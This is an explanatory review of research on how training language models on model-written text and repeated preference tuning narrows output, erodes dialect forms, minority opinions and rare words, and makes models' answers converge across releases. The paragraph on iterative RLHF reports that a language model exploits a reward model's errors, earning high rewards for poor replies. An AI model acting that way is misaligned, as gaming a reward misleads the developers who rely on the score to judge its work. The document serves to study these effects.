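People's preferences may change as they read more model-written text. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite evidence that writing with a language model changes people's vocabulary and can shift their opinions. They extend the model of Ferbach and colleagues so that, after each generation, users' preferences move a fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

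If a model is trained only on the outputs that users pick, any output can become the only one left if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' preferences. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in.

Lock-in can make a form lose even when most people initially prefer it. Suppose the minority form starts at 20%, 60% of judges prefer it, and K is very large. With fixed preferences, it would certainly take over. In a simple version of their model with two unrelated forms, it still takes over if preferences move 10% of the way towards the language model's output in each generation. If they move 20% of the way, judges come to prefer the main form by the fourth generation, before the minority form has caught up, and the main form wins. The outcome depends on how quickly people's preferences adapt, which nobody has measured for competing linguistic forms.

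However, Wei and colleagues prove that with enough original data, the model and the preferences always reach the same end point, wherever they start. Their theorem requires an unrealistic amount of it, though. With the sharp preferences used in their experiments, the theorem's condition allows only about one pick for every ten billion training examples. They accept that the bounds behind the condition are worst cases, and their experiments needed far less original data.

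Wei and colleagues retrained image models on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, a small language model, on news stories about four topics. In the main image experiments, when users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats similarly came to dominate. With 90% original data, all ten classes stayed close to equal shares with either starting preference.

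A smaller set of data can be enough if a developer chooses it carefully. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more each. An evenly balanced set of original pictures fell short when it made up half of the training data. A set designed for these four classes succeeded with only a third, giving final shares between 8.4% and 11.3%. A similar approach could protect minority variants, but the developer would have to know which ones were at risk.

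### Models that train on one another

Real models also learn from the output of other companies' models. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, represent this as a network. Each model trains on its own human data plus a mixture of output from itself and other models. For the simplest networks, where influence is mutual and the models learn without error, they prove that

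final diversity ≤ (diversity of the human data) / (1 + λμ)²

Here λ is the amount of model-written data relative to human data, and μ measures how well connected the network is. "Diversity" means the variance between the models' average outputs.

For example, two models might have human data that contain a form at rates of 10% and 30%. Each model trains half on its own human data and half on an equal mixture of both models' output, so λ and μ are both 1. The models settle at 15% and 25%. The variance between them is a quarter of the variance between their human data, as the formula predicts, but the average is still 20%. Exchange alone makes the models more alike without erasing the form. A form that only one community uses would become less common in that community's model and more common in the others.

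In experiments with four image models, differences between the models usually shrank faster when they exchanged more data, which broadly agrees with the theory. But the theory does not include selection, so it does not cover the case where users everywhere also favour the same form.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports a related experiment in which groups of small language models trained on their own output for up to 20 rounds. As the rounds increased, the best performance came from groups with more distinct models. Using several models may therefore become more useful as a chain gets longer, though good average performance does not guarantee that rare forms survive.

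### Several rounds of preference tuning

Developers also repeat preference tuning. In iterative DPO, a model writes new replies in each round, a judge or a program sorts them into better and worse, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. Each new model therefore starts from the previous model's weights and learns from the previous model's replies.

The effect of repeated rounds on a less preferred form depends on the reference model. If the reference stays the same, further rounds with the same rewards and beta do not change the target. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the effects multiply, and t rounds have the same target as one round with beta divided by t. In the example, three such rounds with beta at 0.1 would reduce the minority form's target share to about one in 770,000.

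In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) measured diversity over repeated rounds of training on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They compared iterative DPO with iterative supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and with a method that alternates the two. After each round, they drew 50 answers to every problem from Mistral-7B. Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds. With iterative DPO, it went from 62% to 71% on grade-school mathematics. But the answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. Variety fell among both correct and incorrect answers, so the loss cannot be explained only by the models making fewer mistakes.

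Most of the improvement seems to have come from choosing better among answers the model could already produce. Wu and colleagues took the problems that only later models solved at the first attempt and found that the earliest model solved nearly all of them when allowed up to 64 attempts.

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, ran six rounds of DPO on the same base model, with the previous round's model as the reference. Diversity fell throughout, and it fell faster when the model wrote 50 solutions per problem than when it wrote ten. Solutions were judged only on whether the final answer was correct, so two correct solutions counted equally and the theoretical target would have preserved both. One likely reason for the loss is that sampling at a temperature of 0.7 with a nucleus threshold of 95% overrepresented common solutions in every round's training data.

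To remedy this, they kept the solutions from all earlier rounds and built the training pairs from solutions that differed as much as possible, after discarding extreme outliers. On grade-school mathematics with 50 solutions per problem, this made the wording of correct solutions 45% more diverse than under ordinary iterative DPO, with almost the same accuracy. Keeping the old solutions without selecting for differences was less reliable, and on harder problems it sometimes reduced diversity slightly.

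Performance often stops improving after a few rounds. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that self-improvement levels off after two or three rounds unless the model gets new information, and suggests falling diversity as a possible cause. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trained models to rewrite formal proofs, also found most of the gains in the first two or three rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports the same pattern for self-rewarding training, in which the model judges its own replies. Developers may therefore have little reason to run long chains, but the example shows that three rounds can make a form extremely rare.

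Some developers also retrain the reward model between rounds. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that this can reinforce the reward model's errors, because the language model exploits them and so shapes the next reward model's training data. They focus on poor-quality replies that earn high rewards, but retraining could affect minority variants in a similar way. Once a model rarely uses a form, judges rarely see it, and the data for a new reward model contain little evidence of how much people like it.

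None of these multi-round experiments tracks a known minority variant. They measure the overall diversity of replies, mostly to mathematics problems, and overall diversity can fall while a particular form holds steady or even spreads. Some curation experiments do follow known categories, but these are classes of pictures, such as airplanes and frogs, or topics of news stories, such as sports and business, not competing forms with the same meaning. A direct test of the predicted decline would start with two equally good forms at known shares, have judges with a known preference compare them, and count both forms after every round.

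## Dialects, smaller languages and minority opinions

The laboratory words *fip* and *tay* meant the same thing, and no group identified with either, but dialect forms can differ in meaning and show a speaker's identity. Speakers of African American English can say "He be doing too much" to mean that someone is always doing too much. If a model rewrites this as "He is doing too much", the sentence loses both the meaning that it happens regularly and the sign of the speaker's dialect. Opinions also carry information, because the share of people who hold one is a fact about a population.

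Dialect is a form of conditioned variation, which people in the experiments often passed on. But a language model uses the same weights for all its users, so it can preserve a dialect only if it responds to signs of who is speaking or to a direct request.

### American and British English

British English is a minority variety in training data. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted how often each form appeared in six collections of pretraining text. Depending on the collection, 73–87% of the spellings and 61–75% of the vocabulary items were American. In 21 public post-training datasets, the American share was 76% overall and 81% in the data on preferences, rewards and safety. These counts do not show that judges preferred American replies.

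The researchers also tested the base and post-trained versions of five models on pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and had the same number of tokens. All ten versions gave the British sentences a lower probability on average, and the gap was larger after post-training in all five models.

Ten models then wrote 50-word answers to general questions. A program classified each answer by how often its phrases appear in American and British books, a method that had correctly classified 93% of news passages. It labelled 66–79% of the answers American, compared with 72–80% of the pretraining text, so the models seem to have roughly matched their data, much as adults do when their input is inconsistent. But the comparison is loose because a 50-word answer may contain few regional clues.

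When the prompt asked for British English, the American share fell to 30–51% for the seven larger models but only to 63–70% for the three smallest. One of those three, StableLM 2, comes from a British developer. Its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, splits every form in the list the same way GPT-4's does, and British spellings take about 5% more tokens than American ones. A model can therefore inherit conventions from another company's model through its tokenizer as well as through data or weights.

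### How reward models score African American English

If a reward model gives lower scores to text in a dialect, preference tuning would select against that dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used rules to translate the prompts and replies from mainstream American English into African American English.

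The 17 reward models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the better reply when the text was translated into African American English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the mainstream replies higher than the translations, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, and all favoured a mainstream reply even when the prompt was in African American English.

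The preference largely disappeared in 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Six reward models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured African American English and two had no significant preference. This may be because reward models penalize awkward writing. In an earlier validation of some of the translation rules, readers rated the naturalness of the results at only 3 out of 5. In most of the human-written pairs, the mainstream text was translated from the African American English original, so a penalty for awkwardness would have counted against the mainstream text. But these texts were unlike the replies that reward models normally score, because most were tweets and they had no prompts.

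Mire and colleagues did not use the reward models to tune a language model, so the effect on a dialect's share is unknown. In theory it could be large, because dialect features appear throughout a reply.

### Producing a dialect on request

Models from 2024 could write African American English, but they often used its features more or less frequently than its speakers do. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three models write interviews in the voice of African Americans from particular cities and compared them with 272 real interviews. The table shows how often three features appeared per 10,000 sentences.

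| Feature | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Multiple negatives ("I don't never have no problems") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Habitual "be" ("He be doing too much") | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

Gemma and Llama overused "ain't", probably the most widely known of these features, and underused the other two. GPT-4o-mini almost never wrote "ain't", but left out forms of "to be", as in "Your mama a weight-lifter", nearly twice as often as people did. The researchers also read ten interviews from each model and found that many dwelt on poverty, violence and single-parent homes.

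The interview prompt specified the speaker's race, gender and city but not the dialect. When a second prompt specified tweets in African American English, Gemma used habitual "be" 36 times per 10,000 sentences, close to the 44 in real tweets, but Llama used it only four times.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) got better results in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* by including two to five real examples in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral continued passages from interviews and tweets, and 228 Black Americans rated the continuations without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The raters judged the models' African American English as authentic as the human text and did not find it mocking or offensive.

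The examples may account for part of the difference between the studies. But both results could be true of the same model, since each passage can sound authentic even if a construction is too rare across thousands of passages. A successor trained on those passages would learn to use the construction too rarely.

### The range of opinions

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They scored each model by how far its answers would have to move along the scale of options to match the public's. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, matched the public less well than the company's base models. It typically gave a single option a probability above 99%, even on questions that divide people, and its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates.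 Asking models to answer as a member of a particular group brought their answers only modestly closer to that group's.

The variety in the base models' answers may not have reflected public opinion accurately. Ada, one of the smallest base models, came closest to the answers of every political and income group, probably because it spread its probability fairly evenly over the options, not because it had learned each group's views.

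Later work also found narrowing, as with Olmo 3's replies to questions about values. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark of arguments for different viewpoints, cites evidence that people who write with a tuned model's help produce more similar texts.

A narrow default would matter less if users could still ask for another view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training damages that ability. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each reflecting one side of a cultural contrast such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini to choose the same side every time.

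With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out. As training continued, they also stopped following instructions to answer from the other side. RLHF and DPO had similar effects, and with a weaker KL penalty the models lost more of their ability to answer from the other side. That ability lasted longer in free-form answers, where some models could still argue for a view they no longer selected from a list, but it eventually declined there too.

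Most of these failures did not look like refusals. When the researchers asked which option expressed the other side, the models usually got that wrong too. Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained the Llama models on this recognition task alone. Recognition and the ability to follow instructions both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default answers stayed largely the same. This quick recovery suggests the models had kept much of the relevant knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from the similar wording of the two tasks.

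The experiment was deliberately extreme, with training data that nearly always favoured one side. Commercial post-training combines many aims and is unlikely to favour a single value so strongly. Still, the results show that a narrow default and an inability to depart from it are separate problems, and that a developer may be able to fix the inability without changing the default.

Dierking and colleagues also propose an objective for changing the default itself. The developer sets a target share for each perspective, and the best model uses each perspective in proportion to

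(share under RLHF)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w

where w, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the target. In the earlier example with beta at 0.1, RLHF reduces the minority form to 0.43%. With a target of 20%, the form would have a share of 3.2% if w is 0.5 and 14.3% if w is 0.9. In two preliminary tests on one language model, a practical version of the method moved the mix of views closer to its target.

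### Smaller languages

*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) argues that multilingual models are causing each language to lose rare words and constructions. Vanmassenhove expects smaller languages and those with many word endings to lose the most, because they make up little of the training data, and suggests that English sentence patterns and idioms may spread into them. She contrasts this with human transmission, which has made languages more structured while large languages have continued to gain words.

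This is a position paper with no new measurements. Its most direct evidence is a 2021 study of machine translation by Vanmassenhove and colleagues. When translating the English "president" into French, the systems used the masculine *président* far more often than the feminine *présidente*, and the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared from their output. The loss matters because the feminine form shows that the presidents are women. Because the study tested translation systems, it does not establish how quickly today's language models lose such forms, or whether smaller languages lose them faster.

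Vanmassenhove also argues that comparisons of diversity should cover many texts by many writers. A model trained on the writing of millions of people may use a wider vocabulary in one text than any single person would, so comparing one model-written text with one human text could make the model seem more diverse. But people differ from one another, while a model's replies to different users tend to be alike.

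Lee (2023), in *On the Amplification of Linguistic Bias through Unintentional Self-reinforcement Learning*, had already suggested why such losses might go unnoticed. Users can often spot and discard text that contains false statements or open prejudice. They are much less likely to notice that a model always uses certain words over others, so these habits can pass into later training data. Lee also suggested that people may pick up the habits, in which case training only on human writing would not remove them. Lee offers no data for either suggestion.

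### Social bias in a chain of biographies

Repeated training can also strengthen an association between a group and a role. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 occupations. The model then wrote new biographies, which were used without selection in the next round of training. In some chains it continued from the first 30 tokens of a human biography, and in others it saw three complete examples. Each round either carried over the previous model's weights or started again from the same earlier model.

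To measure bias, the researchers had each model read human-written biographies and choose between two occupations, such as nurse and physician. For each occupation, they subtracted the accuracy on women's biographies from the accuracy on men's. The overall gap, which is the square root of the average squared difference, was 13.2 percentage points after the first training on human text.

| Chain | Highest gap | Gap after the last round |
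|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Opening words, weights carried over | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Full examples, weights carried over | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Opening words, fresh start | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Full examples, fresh start | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap rose in all four synthetic chains, but in one it then fell most of the way back. That model had probably become worse at the task for everyone. Its accuracy on occupations had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, from 42% to 25%, which is about chance level. The gap also didn't shrink for every occupation. It fell from 20.5 points to 0.2 for attorneys but grew from 8.8 points to 28.7 for nurses, where it favoured women.

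Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias rises before other signs of collapse appear. Results from the first round support this, since the gap grew by at least 2.7 points in every synthetic chain while exam scores fell by less than two points. The evidence from later rounds is less clear. Perplexity kept improving, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, which may have become easier to predict. Exam scores also fell in the chain that used only human text, so some of the decline came from repeated training on biographies.

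The study tests whether a model recognizes a male nurse in human writing, not how often the model writes about one. It therefore shows an existing association growing stronger without selection, but does not track how common a minority variant is.

### When a common standard helps

Losing some variants makes communication easier. Vanmassenhove notes that "radiogram", "Roentgenogram" and "X-ray" were once all used for the same thing, until the shortest replaced the others. She accepts that some researchers would see more uniform language as useful standardization. Lee suggests that children could benefit from reading well-constructed text written by models, and that uniform text could make later models easier to train.

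Speakers of a dialect may not want a model to use it by default. Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations in which they might use a language model. Respondents tended to prefer mainstream English in formal settings such as email and were more open to African American English in casual ones, and many wanted to choose the dialect themselves. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

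A mainstream default can therefore suit many speakers if the model writes their dialect well when asked. But it may still fail to pass the dialect on to later models. Suppose 20% of a model's users speak a dialect, but only 5% of them ask for replies in it. If everyone uses the model equally, the dialect will appear in only 1% of its replies, and so in 1% of the replies used to train a successor.

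## Whether newer releases are less varied than older ones

Companies seldom say how much a new model learned from earlier models' replies. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B v0.3 and GPT-4o, and lists the data sources of all four as "not disclosed". Some companies publish the total amount of training text, such as 18 trillion tokens for Qwen 2.5, but the total does not show how much of the text people wrote.

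DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has disclosed more about its models' ancestry. According to its release notes, as *The One-Word Census* summarizes them, DeepSeek v3-0324 keeps the base model of the earlier V3 but has new post-training, which distilled reasoning from another DeepSeek model, R1. DeepSeek v3.2 was developed from v3-0324 through continued training and a new form of reinforcement learning. Both models therefore inherited weights from an earlier model, and v3-0324 also learned from data generated by R1.

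Variety increased along this chain. In the census, v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in seven. Later training can evidently make output more varied even when it starts from a narrow model's weights.

Other families show indirect signs of inheritance. In 56 of 93 cases, the model with the most similar uncommon answers was a relative. About 43 would be expected from how often and how far each model's answers differ from the most common ones. Relatives therefore seem to share something specific, but it could be weights, data or training methods.

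### The same answers from 105 models

The census measures how much a model's answers differ from those of all the other models. Suppose the other models gave N answers in a category, n of which match this model's answer, and V different answers occurred in total. The answer's score, called surprisal, is

−log₂ ((n + 1) / (N + V))

measured in bits. An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers scores about 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores about 2. A model's overall score is the average over its answers, so a low score means that it mostly gives the same answers as other models.

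In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. For example, when asked for a tree, the models named the oak 95% of the time. Drift alone is unlikely to explain this agreement, because it would tend to leave separate lineages with different favourites. The 87 models from major labs had the same favourite as the 18 other models in 82 categories.

Word frequency alone does not explain the models' favourites either. Of 828 answers for vegetables, 92% were "carrot" and only 4 were "potato", although "potato" is more common in general text. If models had chosen among the answers in proportion to general word frequency, their favourites would have made up 12% of answers on average, not the observed 63%.

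People's answers are more varied than the models'. The census compared the models' answers in 20 categories with lists that American undergraduates wrote around 2004, counting only the first item on each list. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Countries were the main exception, because 66% of the students named the United States.

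Some answers that are common among people have almost disappeared from the models' output. Among the students, 14% named orange as their first fruit. At that rate, the models would have named it about 116 times in 828 answers, but they named it three times. Of their answers other than apple, 77% were mango.

The comparison is not exact because the students wrote lists while the models gave single words. But repeated answers from the same model do not explain the gap. In the 14 categories with full data on people, counting only each model's most frequent answer gave the equivalent of 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for the students.

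### When the common answers appear in training

The census also covered open models after each stage of training. For Olmo 3.1 32B, average surprisal fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. Part of the first drop came from the model learning to answer the question at all. The base model already gave the other models' favourite the highest probability among about six leading answers in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning did not change that figure.

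By contrast, supervised fine-tuning made the word "serendipity" a popular answer, and preference tuning then made it rarer. When asked to pick a word, the base model never chose it in 199 valid answers. The model chose it 14% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

"Serendipity" occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these examples include an imaginary tool that returns random words, with its output written by a model. The tool returned "serendipity" 21 times, more often than any other word. One model may have acquired its preference for the word from another, but the evidence is only a correlation.

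### Conformity across releases

The census tested for a trend in 58 models from six lineages (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek). Within these lineages, newer models tended to have lower surprisal, meaning that they conformed more. The rank correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, where −1 would mean a fall at every release. Chance would produce a correlation this strong about 4% of the time.

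However, companies release both small, fast models and large ones, and the mix changes over time. In the census, comparing only models of the same tier within each lineage weakened the correlation to −0.12, which chance could easily produce. Conformity still rose in GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen.

Among Claude models, surprisal fell from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest of all 105 models. In the fifth generation it rose to 1.67 for Opus 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, though Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 stayed lower, at 1.19 and 1.35. Without Claude, the correlation within tiers is −0.40, but the decision to exclude Claude was made after the results were known.

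Surprisal measures how unusual a model's answers are, which is not quite the same as how varied they are. Claude Fable 5 named gouda every time it was asked for a cheese, and this unusual answer raised its score without making its output more varied. The table therefore also shows the average number of different answers each model gave in eight tries, calculated from the census's results.

| Model | Surprisal (bits) | Different answers in eight tries |
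|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.06 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | 1.61 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 3.6 |

The GPT and Gemini models became more conformist and less varied, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 differs much more from other models than Sonnet 4.5 did and is hardly more varied. Claude's reversal may therefore mean that some newer models' most common answers are unusual, not that these models have regained many minority answers.

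### What else could change the scores

The panel contains more new models than old ones, which could make old models look unusual. Scoring every model against equal numbers of models from each of three periods barely changed the ranking, so the imbalance is not a serious problem.

Reasoning is a more important complication. Older models such as GPT-3.5 lacked it, so part of the apparent trend may come from newer models reasoning by default. Across the 25 models in the census that can reason before answering but let users turn this off, surprisal averaged 1.54 bits with normal settings and 2.10 with reasoning off. Companies also control sampling. At a requested temperature of 0, which should remove nearly all random variation, 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before.

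The format of the reply also affects how varied the answers are. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated the census on a smaller scale but asked for answers in JSON, a format that computer programs use to exchange data. The share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Developers who collect training data in JSON may get fewer minority variants than people who chat with the same models.

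### Measuring similarity in longer replies

Longer replies seldom match exactly, so researchers often compare their embeddings, numerical summaries of meaning like those used for Olmo 3's semantic diversity scores. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 real requests. On a scale where identical texts score 1, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

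Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Random pairs of replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2, mostly because they answered different requests. Jiang and colleagues describe this range as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried a fairer comparison by pairing replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they identified the ideas, 20% to 32% of these pairs had a similarity score above 0.8. Some similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. But the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a question does not explain all of their similarity.

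They also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, a chart in which metaphors about time appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. In replies from 43 of the original models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving, so the replies were concentrated on one dominant image, with many rare ones, rather than split between two. In a separate sample from 15 newer models, 26 of the 37 images appeared only in replies that listed several metaphors. This fits the earlier finding that models can often list variants they seldom produce on their own.

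It is unclear whether people's answers would be more varied than the models', because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers online but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Why replies from different companies look more alike

*Artificial Hivemind* describes models at one point in time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) looks for a trend across 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, using the same 100 requests and a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of ten everyday objects.

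Models released in the same period by different companies became more similar over nine release periods. The distance between them, measured as one minus similarity, fell from about 0.50 to under 0.40 on the creativity test and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the other requests. The trend was downward in all 1,000 repeats of the analysis, each using one randomly chosen model per company in each period.

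Each model answered each prompt only once, so this measure combines two kinds of change. Suppose that *a* and *b* are the average embeddings of all the replies that models A and B might give to a prompt. If every embedding has length 1, the expected distance between a reply from A and a reply from B is

½ (spread of A + spread of B) + ½ |a − b|²

where a model's spread is the average distance between two of its own replies. The result can fall because the models' typical replies become more alike, or because each model repeats itself more. One reply per prompt cannot show which happened.

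Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured the two separately. They tested five families of open models, using one release per family from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each model gave at least 30 usable replies to each of 279 requests, and they compared the replies on 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, structure and style.

Newer models were more repetitive, with less variation within each model on 17 of the 22 measures that changed clearly, but they differed more from one another on 14 of 21.

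The distance between models fell by 10% on the embedding measure, in line with the trend that Patel and colleagues had found. But in a sentence-by-sentence comparison, the differences grew by 9.6%. On 90 pairs of replies, the sentence measure correlated better with people's judgments of meaning (0.61) than the embedding measure did (0.42).

Repetition may explain some of the disagreement. Across 18 recent models, the average embedding distance was 0.101 between replies from the same model and 0.176 between replies from different models. By the formula above, variation within each model accounts for more than half of the distance between models. If that variation shrinks, models can look more alike even when their typical replies are no closer.

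The trends also differed by feature. Models became more alike in their use of lists, but much less alike in how they ended their replies. The sizes of the models studied varied from year to year. The models were also relatively small and open, so larger commercial models may have changed differently.

Models can differ more from one another without any one of them being more varied. If one model always wrote "couch" and another always wrote "sofa", both words would survive in the combined output, but neither model would vary. The nouns in the *fip* and *tay* experiment ended up much the same way.

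Models can differ widely in how often they use contractions. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, compared six models from their 2026 group and found rates ranging from about 1,200 to more than 30,000 contractions per million words. Someone who uses only one assistant may rarely see "don't", even though other models use it often. As a group, the 2026 models also wrote differently from the 2024 ones, but each model had its own style.

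### Older base models and newer assistants

Gude and colleagues looked for changes in grammar and vocabulary. They gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had them write the opening paragraph. A program based on a detailed grammar of English then identified the constructions and types of word in each paragraph.

The newspaper's own writing changed little between 2023 and 2025. The newer models used a narrower range of constructions and, especially, of word types than the older ones. The 2023 models had used a wider range of word types than the journalists.

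This does not show that newer releases are less varied in general, because the older models were all base models and the newer ones were tuned to follow instructions. The stages of Olmo 3 show that post-training can greatly reduce variety even within a single release.

The prompts differed too. The older models continued the text, while the newer ones were told to write like a professional journalist and produce several sentences. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up 35–39% of the older models' output but only 1–4% of the newer models'. A fairer test would use the same prompts and compare old base models with new ones, and old assistants with new ones.

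### Human writing over the same period

Models' habits could also reach later models through human writing, as Lee suggested. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

Vocabulary became more varied after language models came into wide use. A measure of this variety that adjusts for text length rose by 19% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, the largest change between consecutive three-year periods in the conference's history. Sentence length did not become more uniform.

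Shared phrasing increased slightly. In the decade before 2021, at most 0.41% of four-word sequences in each yearly sample appeared in more than one paper. The share rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025, then fell back to 0.39% in 2026. Language models cannot have started the increase, because it began before authors had access to them as writing tools.

Individual words changed much faster. "Delve", which many people associate with AI writing, rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, possibly because authors began to avoid it. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 and then 1.23. Human writers may reject some of the words that models use often while adopting others.

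These results come from one academic field, and the researchers could not tell which authors had used language models. The conference also grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, bringing in new authors who may write differently. Papers could be more similar to one another even if each uses a more varied vocabulary.

### What the trends cannot show about cause

Newer models also differ from older ones in size, data, post-training and reasoning, so a fall in variety across releases may have causes other than inheritance. Companies may use similar methods or buy similar data, and Patel and colleagues note that they cannot account for hidden distillation between companies.

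Steady variety across releases would be just as hard to interpret, because a newer model could lose some forms and then regain them from new human text or replace them with others.

To test for transmission, researchers would need to change what a model inherits while keeping everything else the same. *The One-Word Census* proposes doing this for the word "serendipity" by fine-tuning an open base model with and without the model-written examples that contain it, then checking whether the model favours the word only when those examples are included. A similar experiment could remove a minority variant from the inherited examples and measure how much human text the new model needs to keep using that variant.
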